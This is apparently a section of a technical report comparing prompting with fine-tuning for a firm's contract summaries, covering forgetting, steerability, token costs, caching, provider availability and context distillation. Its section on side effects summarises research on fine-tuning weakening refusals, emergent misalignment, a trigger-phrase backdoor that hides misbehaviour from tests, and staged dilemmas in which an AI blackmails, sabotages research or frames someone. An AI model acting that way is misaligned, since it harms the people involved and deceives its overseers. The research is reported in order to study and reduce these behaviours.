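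In both experiments, though, the fine-tuned models learned from much richer information about what people liked. When Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues gave both methods the same few dozen examples, supervised fine-tuning had no advantage on first turns. Prompting also won in tests by Cho and colleagues and by Goyal, Li and Durrett, but the prompted model started out better. A fair test for the firm would use the same model and the same approved summaries for both methods.

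The models in both experiments, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. Newer models follow written instructions better, which should help prompting, but they may also learn more from fine-tuning. The results don't show which effect is larger.

The texts in these studies were also short. The firm's summaries are about as long as the author imitations, but its contracts are much longer than the studies' inputs. PRISM-X trained on examples of at most 1,500 tokens, less than 4% of the length of one contract. The fine-tuned author models started from a description of a single passage, so they didn't have to choose what to include. To summarize a contract, a model must make that choice from 100 pages. Experiments such as PrefEval did use long inputs, but an LLM judged the answers.

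## Control that is lost when a behaviour is trained in

Suppose a client complains that the firm's summaries never mention which country's law governs the contract. If the house style is in the prompt, an editor can read the current rules, add a line, and see the effect in a new summary within minutes. The model may not follow the new line every time, but the firm knows exactly what it asked for. It can include the line only for this client. If the line is a mistake, deleting it restores the old behaviour in the next conversation, because the weights never changed.

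A fine-tuned house style is harder to manage than one written in a prompt. It consists of changes to millions or billions of weights, which nobody can read as rules. Editors can reread the training summaries, but those don't show which of their features the model picked up. To change one rule, the firm has to prepare new examples, train again and repeat its tests. It can restore the old weights if it kept a copy, but that also removes the rules it still wants.

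Training can also make a model less responsive to later prompts and change behaviour unrelated to the training data. There is good evidence for both effects, though almost all of it comes from short inputs.

### Eliciting a skill and overriding a habit

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability elicitation from in-context steerability. Capability elicitation brings out what a model can already do. For example, a model can infer from a few translated sentences that it should translate, and its standard for a good translation doesn't have to change. In-context steerability is the ability to override usual behaviour based on new information in the prompt. A model needs it to write emails in one person's style, because many emails would be acceptable and only the samples show which kind this person writes.

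To measure steerability, researchers collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In some, the model predicts a person's survey answers from that person's earlier answers. In others, it generates further draws from an unknown distribution of numbers, or more texts of the same kind. They compared the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B with the same developers' instruction-tuned versions. They tried three prompt formats on each instruction-tuned model and counted only the best result.

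| Measure | Comparisons | Instruction-tuned model worse | No clear difference | Instruction-tuned model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on steering tasks | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Loss on free-text steering tasks | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Accuracy on general capability tasks | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

In both accuracy rows, the published counts add up to one less than the total. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answers a person prefers, a task close to what instruction tuning trains for.

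Instruction tuning damages the models' probabilities much more than their first choices. On one set of survey questions, base Gemma predicted the person's answer correctly 42.1% of the time and instruction-tuned Gemma 40.4%. But the base model typically gave the actual answer a probability of 22% (a loss of 1.50), and the instruction-tuned model only 1.7% (a loss of 4.10). The instruction-tuned model was far too confident in its own guesses. Both kinds of model averaged about 43% accuracy across the five multiple-choice datasets that Sorensen and colleagues held out for testing.

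The firm wants one good summary. The free-text results are closer to that task than the fairly mild accuracy figures, because they measure how well a model predicts human writing after seeing samples of it. They don't show whether readers would notice the difference.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create habits too strong for examples to override, or that developers train too much on tasks with a single right answer, but they didn't test either explanation. They also limited every prompt to 1,024 tokens, about a fortieth of the length of the firm's contract, so the results don't show whether steerability gets worse as inputs grow.

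### How Spectrum Tuning works

Spectrum Tuning is the remedy they propose. It is supervised fine-tuning on prompts that contain many examples of the same task:

1. Pick a task, such as one person's survey answers, and take its description and a set of inputs and outputs.
2. Shuffle the examples.
3. Write out the description followed by the examples. In a fifth of cases, leave the description out.
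4. Compute the loss on every output, but not on the description or the inputs. If there is no description, skip the first output too, because nothing yet indicates what the task is.
5. Update the weights and move on to another task, going through the data only once.

With $z$ for the description and $(x_k, y_k)$ for the examples, the loss for a task is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k} \log P_\theta(y_k \mid z, x_0, y_0, \dots, x_{k-1}, y_{k-1}, x_k)$$

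The model must predict the first output from the description alone. If many answers would fit, it minimises its average loss by giving each the right probability. For later outputs, it can lower the loss by adjusting to the examples it has already seen. Training for only one pass makes it harder to memorise the answers.

The table shows average losses on tasks from sources not used in training, relative to Spectrum Tuning applied to a base model. Lower is better.

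| Model | Multiple-choice loss | Free-text loss |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Instruction-tuned | 2.62 | 1.30 |
| Base, then Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruction-tuned, then Spectrum Tuning | 1.08 | 1.05 |

On free text, the method mostly preserves what a base model can already do. The last row is more useful to a firm that starts from an instruction-tuned model, because it suggests that training can undo most of the damage. But models trained with Spectrum Tuning generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on tests of general ability, and in conversation they often missed requirements such as "in five words". A firm with a 300-word limit would therefore lose some control over length.

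### A narrower range of outputs

Overconfidence also makes a model repeat itself. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 tasks that each have many valid answers and had every model produce 100 outputs per task. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are. A program then counted the different valid answers. These are the averages over the three model families:

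| Model | Description only | Three examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6 | 37 | 44 |
| Instruction-tuned | 12 | 22 | 21 |
| Base, then Spectrum Tuning | 37 | 42 | 49 |
| Instruction-tuned, then Spectrum Tuning | 33 | 42 | 45 |

The instruction-tuned models gave valid answers more than 70% of the time, but they mostly repeated the same few. Instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen averaged only five or six different valid answers from a description. With only a description, fewer than 20% of the base models' outputs were valid, so these models needed examples to show them what to produce. Raising the temperature makes outputs more varied, but Spectrum Tuning still gave the largest number of different valid answers when each model was run at its best temperature.

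Narrow fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the base model Llama-2-7B on programming questions and had it write 50 solutions to each test problem. After full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, the model wrote fewer different solutions than before. After LoRA, which trains only a small add-on, the number fell less. The count is crude because it treats two programs as different even if they differ only by a space.

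The firm mostly wants uniformity in the summaries themselves, but having little variation becomes a problem when it wants several drafts to choose from. Preference tuning needs pairs in which one draft is clearly better, and ten nearly identical drafts won't provide many.

### Forgetting other skills

Biderman and colleagues also measured what Llama-2-7B lost when it learned to program. After training on programming questions, its average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science was 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with a LoRA add-on of rank 64. A higher rank gives the add-on more trainable numbers, and here it led to more learning and more forgetting. At rank 64, the model solved 41.7% of the programming problems after four passes through the data, compared with a best of 49.7% for full fine-tuning. At rank 256, it matched full fine-tuning on programming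 and still forgot less.

LoRA's advantage was much smaller in mathematics, where rank 256 ended at 56.7% on the same three tests and full fine-tuning at 55.9%. When trained on a mix of conversations and everyday language tasks, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality even at low ranks, and it had forgotten less after six passes. A house style is probably closer to that mix than to programming, so a small add-on may be enough for the firm.

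A model can lose old skills even when fine-tuning trains only a small add-on, as LoRA does. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even when both have learned the new task equally well, but can cause more if the learning rate is too high. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA substantially reduced performance on earlier tasks. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for those tasks recovered about four percentage points.

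How the training examples are made also matters. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the instruction-tuned model Qwen 2.5 3B. They trained dozens of versions on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested each on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially. The difference was greatest in mathematics.

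They explain it by how far training moves the model's outputs on the new task. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the new task's inputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ is the model after it. The measure is zero if training changes nothing, and it grows when training makes the old model's likely outputs improbable.

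A toy experiment shows how two equally successful models can differ in this respect. A small network learns to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counts as a correct answer for an image of a 4. Suppose the network starts out answering "4" 90% of the time and "0" 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both answers, so it doesn't favour changing the proportions, and the divergence stays at zero. SFT on labels that always use "0" for even digits might change the proportions to 1% and 99%. The network would be no more accurate than before, but the divergence would be 3.8.

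In the toy experiment, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method the researchers used. In the language models it accounted for 71%. When the researchers chose the SFT labels to keep the divergence as small as possible, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on the choice of labels, and SFT doesn't necessarily forget more. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning's advantage came from training on bad outputs as well as good ones. They found that it came from training on outputs the model had just produced. DPO on a stored set of pairs doesn't use such outputs, so it may not share the advantage.

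If this carries over to summaries, the firm's editors should correct the model's own drafts and change only what the house style requires. Summaries written from scratch would differ from those drafts in many ways that don't matter to readers, and training on them would change the model more than necessary.

Models also forget after training on long inputs, as they did with ordinary SFT and DPO in Chen and colleagues' experiments. But careful training can avoid visible losses. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as violating privacy. For each kind, it found a method that improved the target benchmarks without degrading the trained model's capabilities.

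### Side effects on safety and character

Fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model, even on harmless data, can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a standard collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent them 330 harmful requests. The share of answers that GPT-4 rated as fully harmful rose from below 1% to about 16% for the chat version of Llama-2-7B, and from 5.5% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are now old, and the size of the effect may be quite different today. The result is still a good reason for the firm to repeat any safety tests after fine-tuning, even if all its data are contract summaries.

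Narrow training can also change a model's character. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws. They then asked the model a selected set of eight questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were malicious or hostile to people, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

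In one variation of the experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and the same kind of code produced no broad change in the model's behaviour. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself. In the other variation, the insecure code appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model then misbehaved when the trigger was present and seemed normal without it, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

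Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced a stronger effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, where models fine-tuned on data such as bad medical advice gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. A rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reported a partial remedy in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, where fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour.

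The firm has no reason to train on insecure code, but it could easily collect summaries that play down a contract's risks, because clients like good news. Such summaries somewhat resemble bad medical advice, but nobody seems to have tested whether training on them would change a model more broadly. The DPO models in PRISM-X, which learned from people's ratings of chats, did become more sycophantic.

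### How far trained behaviour carries over

Developers often want training to have broad, beneficial effects. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in staged dilemmas, where the model works on its own towards a goal and gets an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour after training on different data.

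| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The result in the second row is surprisingly weak, given that every example showed the assistant refusing an opportunity much like those in the test. For the third row, the researchers had the model write its answers under an extra instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and opposed to deception, and removed that instruction before training. These answers included reasons for the assistant's behaviour.

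Training on similar dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The advice data did better on the audits, even though it consists of ordinary conversations in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant takes no action. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer after comparing it with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

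Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The best mixture lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The trained character still depended on cues in the prompt. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

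OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar approach, training a model on documents about misaligned or well-behaved AIs before the later stages that turn it into an assistant. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and independent work, the two kinds of documents made no substantial difference. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

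The evidence is less contradictory than it looks. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training, on cases like the test, didn't carry over, and their successes came after many attempts with different data. The later training may also explain part of the disagreement with OpenAI. In Anthropic's experiment, the reinforcement learning targeted harmful behaviour and so pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas there is no particular reason to expect training in reasoning to preserve their effect. Lindsey, who works with the newest models, gives a general judgement that doesn't rule out some methods working well.

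It is still hard to predict how far a house style will spread. Training on insecure code changed GPT-4o's answers about people, while training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour barely changed Claude's behaviour in nearly identical situations. A firm that trains on supply contracts would therefore have to test the model on leases, where it wants the style, and on customer letters, where it may not. The results with advice data suggest that editors could also try adding a sentence to each training example explaining why the summary leads with one deadline and omits another. However, a style may have fewer underlying reasons to learn than ethics does.

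### Mixed data and detachable adapters

The usual protection against forgetting is to mix some of the old kind of data into the new. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT by continuing to train on pretraining text during reinforcement learning, which reduced the drop in its scores on standard language tests. Bai and colleagues likewise mixed short conversations with their long documents. Qi and colleagues added safety examples to harmless data, which helped but didn't fully restore the original refusals. Mixing also protects only the behaviours that developers think to include in the data.

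A LoRA add-on, or adapter, gives back some of the control that a prompt offers. Because the original weights stay frozen, the firm can attach the adapter for contract summaries and detach it for everything else, which keeps the side effects out of other work. But the firm can't remove one rule from the adapter and keep the rest. While attached, the adapter can also do as much harm as any other training, as the rank-1 experiment by Turner and colleagues shows. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Anthropic describes a related idea, in which developers confine knowledge with dangerous uses to modules they can switch on or off.

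### Training that keeps the prompt effective

Neither mixed data nor an adapter ensures that the model will still respond to new examples in its prompt. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied this by fine-tuning four open models with one to eight billion parameters on translation, database queries and converting requests into a formal language. They then put five worked examples in the prompt and varied how closely these resembled the new input.

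In translation, ordinary fine-tuning weakened the models' use of examples. When the prompt contained a very similar example, a fine-tuned model did worse than the same model before fine-tuning. Putting examples in the training prompts seems an obvious solution, but it depended on which examples the researchers chose:

- **Random examples** made the problem worse. They seldom help with the input at hand, so the model learned to rely on its weights and gained little even from a nearly identical example.
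- **The most similar examples** kept the model responsive to its prompt. But it learned less of the task itself, did worse when nothing similar was available, and was somewhat more likely to copy from an irrelevant example.
- **A mixture** avoided both problems. Some training prompts had random examples, some had similar ones, and some had one that was likely to be similar among several random ones. The researchers also added a few paraphrases of the input with the correct answer.

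The third kind of prompt in the mixture teaches the model to tell a useful example from a useless one. Malu and colleagues tested for blind copying by attaching the answers in the prompt to the wrong inputs. A model that matches inputs should give the answer now attached to the most similar input, while a model that copies blindly may give any of the answers. In a contract summary, a model that copies blindly could include a deadline from another client's contract.

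The firm could try something similar by including a few old summaries in each training prompt, some from related contracts and some not. To keep written rules effective too, it could vary them during training, so that a prompt with "parties first" is paired with a summary that puts the parties first. If every training example has the deadline at the top, the model can learn to produce that order without using the prompt's instructions. The experiments by Malu and colleagues used short inputs and at most five examples, so it is unclear whether a model trained this way would still follow a changed rule placed before a 40,000-token contract.

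## What each method costs on long inputs

With fine-tuning, the firm gives up some control but can remove text from its prompts, which providers charge for by the token. The saving depends on which text it removes. Suppose a contract is 40,000 tokens, the house rules are 1,000, and a summary is 500. In a prompt containing only the rules and the contract, the rules are about 2% of the input. Adding five demonstrations, each with a different old contract of the same length and its summary, would add 202,500 tokens, or 83% of the resulting prompt.

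A firm that relies on written rules would therefore save almost nothing by fine-tuning. Most of its bill is for reading the new contract, which a fine-tuned model has to read too. Kirk and colleagues report that in PRISM-X, the prompted model used 38 times as many tokens as the fine-tuned one to personalise its answers. But 38 times a soft prompt of ten vectors is only about 380 tokens, or 1% of a contract.

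Most experiments on demonstrations don't show how much space long ones take up. In the study by Bertsch and colleagues, the average demonstration had between 21 and 168 tokens, depending on the dataset. The firm's five demonstrations take up as much space as about 1,200 demonstrations of 168 tokens each.

Some providers also charge more per token for long prompts. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists an input price for Gemini 3.1 Pro of $2 per million tokens in prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 in longer ones, with the higher price applying to the whole prompt. Five demonstrations would push the firm's prompt over that limit, doubling the input price for the new contract as well as for the demonstrations. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists no such surcharge for the company's recent models on prompts of up to a million tokens.

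### How prompt caching works

The firm would send the same rules and demonstrations with every contract, so the provider can avoid reprocessing them. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two requests that begin with the same 203,500 tokens have the same keys and values for those tokens. The provider stores them after the first request and loads them for the second, which is called key-value caching or prompt caching.

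The match has to start at the first token and ends at the first difference. If an editor changes one word in the rules, every token after it attends to different text, so its keys and values change from the second layer on and the stored ones can't be reused. The firm should therefore put its rules and demonstrations first and the new contract last.

This order conflicts slightly with the evidence that models follow rules better when the rules come after the input. A 1,000-token copy of the rules after the contract is charged at full price, which is less than a cent at the highest input price in the table below.

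Choosing different demonstrations for each contract costs more, because the prompt stops matching the cached text near the start. On a task with 77 categories, Bertsch and colleagues found that retrieving the most similar example beat picking one at random by 51.5 points when the prompt had one demonstration. With 1,500 demonstrations, retrieval was only 4.9 points better, so a single cached set did nearly as well. But the firm can't fit 1,500 contracts in a prompt, and choosing demonstrations well may matter more when there are only five.

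The table shows what one summary costs in late 2026. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, and the last three columns are in cents. The prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* as of 21 November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and Google Cloud's list as of 30 November, which gives Gemini 4 Carbon's price from 1 December.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Rules only | Rules and five demonstrations, no cache | The same, cached |
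|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | 34.8 | 196.8 | 42.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | 34.8 | 196.8 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 17.4 | 98.4 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.50 | 0.15 | 9.00 | 6.6 | 37.0 | 9.5 |

With caching, the five demonstrations add 8 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra instead of $1.62. The rows aren't strictly comparable across providers, because one model can split the same contract into more tokens than another.

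The last column also leaves out the cost of filling the cache. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. With GPT-6.2 Astra, storing the rules and demonstrations for 30 minutes costs $2.04, while sending them without a cache costs $1.63. Caching therefore pays off if a second contract arrives within the half hour. Storing them for 12 hours pays off from the third contract. A firm that summarises one contract a day would pay more with caching than without it.

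Google charges an hourly storage fee for explicit caching, which the customer sets up. In August 2026, Google Cloud's fee for Gemini 3.5 Flash was $1 per million tokens per hour, or about 20 cents an hour for this prompt. Each use of the cache saves about 27 cents, so the firm needs to process a contract at least once every 80 minutes or so to cover the fee.

### What caching doesn't save

The stored keys and values take up a lot of memory. In Llama 3.1-8B, each of the 32 layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, each a list of 128 numbers. The total is 65,536 numbers per token, or 131 kilobytes at two bytes per number. One demonstration of 40,500 tokens therefore needs 5.3 gigabytes, about a third as much as the model's weights.

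The model also still has to attend to the cached tokens. While it reads the new contract, each attention head compares every contract token with every token before it. This takes about 0.84 billion comparisons with only the rules in front, and about 8.9 billion with the five demonstrations. Each token of the summary then requires about six times as many comparisons as it would without the demonstrations. The customer pays a flat price for cached tokens, but the extra comparisons can still slow the answer down.

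Bertsch and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be better than prompting with 1,000 when efficiency matters most, even if accuracy is similar. They add that running several specialised models may cost more than running one general model with different prompts.

### When training pays for itself

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) was an early and influential comparison that favored training. It compared an 11-billion-parameter model with a small trained add-on to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and received demonstrations in its prompt. The smaller model was more accurate and needed over a thousand times less computation per request. Training the add-on took about as much computation as 20 requests to GPT-3. But much of the difference in computation per request came from model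 size, and the inputs were short. The paper also measured computation rather than the prices customers pay, which today include a large discount for cached text.

With prices, the number of requests after which training has paid for itself is

$$N^* = \frac{F}{p_c(m+d) + (p_{\text{in}}-q_{\text{in}})\,n + (p_{\text{out}}-q_{\text{out}})\,o}$$

$F$ is the cost of preparing the data and training. The prompt has $m$ tokens of instructions, $d$ of demonstrations and $n$ of new input, and the output has $o$ tokens. The prompted model's prices are $p_c$ for cached text, $p_{\text{in}}$ for other input and $p_{\text{out}}$ for output. The tuned model's prices are $q_{\text{in}}$ for input and $q_{\text{out}}$ for output. The denominator is the saving per request. The formula assumes that the tuned model needs no instructions or demonstrations in its prompt and that the cached text is available for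 every request.

Gemini 3.5 Flash is a good example because Google publishes all the prices. The August list prints a training price of $0.01, which must be per 1,000 tokens, or $10 per million, since Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* gave $1.00 per million in 2025 for a model that the newer list shows at $0.001. Google charges for every token in the dataset on each pass. If the firm trains on 200 contracts and their summaries for three passes, it pays for 24.3 million tokens, or $243. About 99% of that is for the contract tokens, which are not counted in the training loss.

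That is all of $F$ if the firm already has 200 good summaries. If editors have to read the contracts first, at one and a half to two hours each, they need about 350 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, $F$ rises to about $17,700. The table uses Google's price for the global region, where a tuned model costs the same per token as the original.

| In the prompt besides the new contract | Saving per summary | Break-even if the summaries exist | Break-even if editors must write them |
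|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | $0.00015 | 1.6 million | 118 million |
| Rules and five summaries without contracts | $0.0005 | 460,000 | 34 million |
| Rules and five full demonstrations | $0.03 | 8,000 | 580,000 |

Without caching, the firm would break even on training after 800 summaries, compared with prompting with full demonstrations. The cache discount raises that number tenfold. If example summaries without their contracts work as well as full demonstrations, the firm would have to process hundreds of thousands of contracts before training saved it any money.

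### When training never pays for itself

The term $(p_{\text{in}}-q_{\text{in}})\,n$ is zero in this example, but a long input makes any difference in price matter a great deal. Outside the global region, Google charges 1.5 times as much for a tuned model as for the original. A firm with confidential contracts may well need processing to stay in one region. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, input then costs $1.65 per million tokens for the original and $2.475 for the tuned version. The terms in the denominator for the prompt with five full demonstrations are:

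- 3.36 cents saved on the rules and demonstrations
- 3.30 cents extra for reading the contract
- 0.25 cents extra for writing the summary

The total is −0.19 cents, so each summary costs more with the tuned model, and training never pays for itself however many contracts the firm handles. With only rules in the prompt, the loss is 3.5 cents per summary. For a 1,000-token letter with the same five demonstrations, the tuned model would save about 3 cents, so the length of the new input reverses the result.

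Hidden reasoning can again change which method is cheaper. Google bills it as output, so 5,000 tokens of reasoning would add about 5 cents to each summary from the prompted model at the regional price. For Gemini 2.5, Google Cloud recommended turning reasoning off or to its lowest setting in tuned models, because the training data contain answers without reasoning. If the tuned model can work without reasoning, the firm saves more on reasoning than on demonstrations. But choosing which of eight deadlines to include may need some reasoning, so the firm would have to check that the summaries don't get worse.

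The best financial argument for fine-tuning on long inputs is probably that it can let a smaller model replace a larger one. Gemini 4 Carbon with only rules in its prompt costs 17 cents per summary, while a tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash costs 6.5 cents in the global region. The saving covers the cost of training after about 2,300 summaries, or 168,000 if editors have to write the examples. Nearly all of that saving comes from using a cheaper model, and the untuned Gemini 3.5 Flash with the rules in its prompt costs about the same as the tuned one. Training is therefore worth the money only if the cheaper model isn't good enough with prompting alone and training makes it good enough.

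### Which models customers can still fine-tune

Fine-tuning may not be available to the firm. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says the company is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it shut out organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers won't be able to start new training. The fine-tuning price list now includes only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from April 2025 and both due for retirement, so customers can't use the service to fine-tune GPT-6.2 Astra.

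Even for existing customers, the older models are poor value on long inputs. A tuned GPT-4.1 costs $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, which comes to 12.6 cents per contract summary. The much newer GPT-6.2 Sol, which is cheaper than Astra, costs 10.5 cents per summary with all five demonstrations cached.

In August 2026, the newest Gemini model that Google had opened to tuning was 3.5 Flash, which supported supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Google offered preference tuning only for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. It is unclear whether Google has since opened Gemini 4 to tuning. For Gemini 2.5, Google also limited each training example to 131,072 tokens, which is enough for one of the firm's contracts but not for a long book.

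Anthropic's price list did not include fine-tuning in October 2026. Tessl, a software company, wrote after OpenAI's announcement that business customers could still fine-tune Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for its cloud customers, but it will retire the tuned models on 31 March 2027.

The firm could still fine-tune an open-weight model, since anyone with the weights can train it. In August, Google listed training for Qwen 3 32B at $6.57 per million tokens, so training on the firm's 200 examples would cost about $160. The firm would then have to pay for hardware to run the model, or pay someone else to run it. A firm that wants the strongest model often has to choose between prompting that model and fine-tuning a weaker one.

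### Labelling and evaluation

Training fees are usually a small part of the cost. Chakrabarty and colleagues spent a median of $81 per author on training and generating text, but they used existing books as examples. For the firm, 350 hours of editing cost about 70 times as much as the training run. Having editors correct drafts could reduce the editing cost, although they would still need to read the contract to notice a missing deadline. Prompting also needs good summaries, but five take only about nine hours.

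Both methods need testing, and with long inputs some tests take much longer than others. If 90 out of 100 sample summaries meet the house style, the true rate is probably within about six percentage points of 90%. An editor can check length, order and wording in a few minutes per summary without opening the contract. Checking that nothing important is missing means reading all 100 contracts, which takes 150 to 200 hours. An LLM judge based on Gemini 3.5 Flash could read the same contracts and summaries for about $6, but the firm would first need to know how often the judge is wrong.

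### Replacing the model

A tuned model works only as long as its provider runs the base model. OpenAI scheduled tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on 23 October 2026, 18 months after the date in that model's name. If the firm's tuned model lasted equally long, it would have to process about 440 contracts a month to break even at 8,000 contracts, or about 32,000 a month to break even at 580,000.

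The firm can reuse its approved summaries to train a replacement model, so it pays mainly for another training run and more tests. Preference pairs may be less useful for the new model if the rejected outputs were the old model's drafts, because the new model makes different mistakes. The firm may also have no suitable new model to train. The forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* came from a developer who relied on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro and had to plan a move to Gemini 3. At the time, Google had scheduled the old model's shutdown for June 2026 and didn't offer tuning for any Gemini 3 model. By August, Google had added tuning for two of the smaller Gemini 3 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was still on its price list.

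Prompts also need upkeep when the model changes. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster change. It advises running representative requests on the old and new models and comparing the outputs, speed and cost before switching. The new model may follow the same rules differently. Cho and colleagues found that a prompt built around one model's mistakes worked badly on another.

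Storing prompts with a provider creates another dependency. OpenAI scheduled its reusable-prompt service and evaluation platform to shut down on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move their prompts into their own code. For the firm, that means copying some text and testing that it still works. Changing the house style in a prompt is also simple, and refilling the cache costs about $2 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices. With a tuned model, the editors would have to correct every training summary that follows the old rule.

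## Methods that combine prompting and training

If a prompted model writes the training summaries, the firm's written rules remain the source of the training data. The firm can edit a rule, have the model write the summaries again and repeat the training.

### Context distillation

Context distillation, which the training for PrefEval resembled, moves the effect of a prompt into the weights. For the firm it would work like this:

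1. Write the best possible prompt, with the house rules and perhaps some demonstrations.
2. Run the model with that prompt on a few hundred contracts. Record the summaries, or better, the probability of every possible next token.
3. Give a copy of the model the same contracts without the rules and demonstrations, and train it to match the recording.

Researchers call the prompted model the teacher and the copy the student. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) writes the objective with the prompt $c$ and the input $x$ as separate symbols:

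$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the frozen teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. Shenfeld and colleagues used this divergence to measure how far training moves a model. Suppose the teacher starts a summary with "Payment" 90% of the time and "This" 10% of the time, while the student uses them 20% and 80% of the time. The divergence at that position is 1.15, and it reaches zero when the percentages match. SFT on the teacher's summaries has the same goal, but the student learns less from each token because a summary shows only the word the teacher picked.

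Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* and explained why fine-tuning on the text of a prompt doesn't have the same effect as prompting. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on that list learns to count but not to start at 64. Similarly, fine-tuning on the firm's rulebook would mostly teach a model to write similar text rather than to follow the rules.

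Their prompt contained 4,600 words of conversations, 14 in total, with a polite and helpful assistant, and took up most of an 8,192-token window. They ran a 52-billion-parameter model with this prompt on ordinary text and on questions from the website Stack Exchange, stored the 50 most probable tokens at each position, and trained the student models on those. The students did about as well as the prompted models on many tests. People talking to both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation made the model slightly worse.

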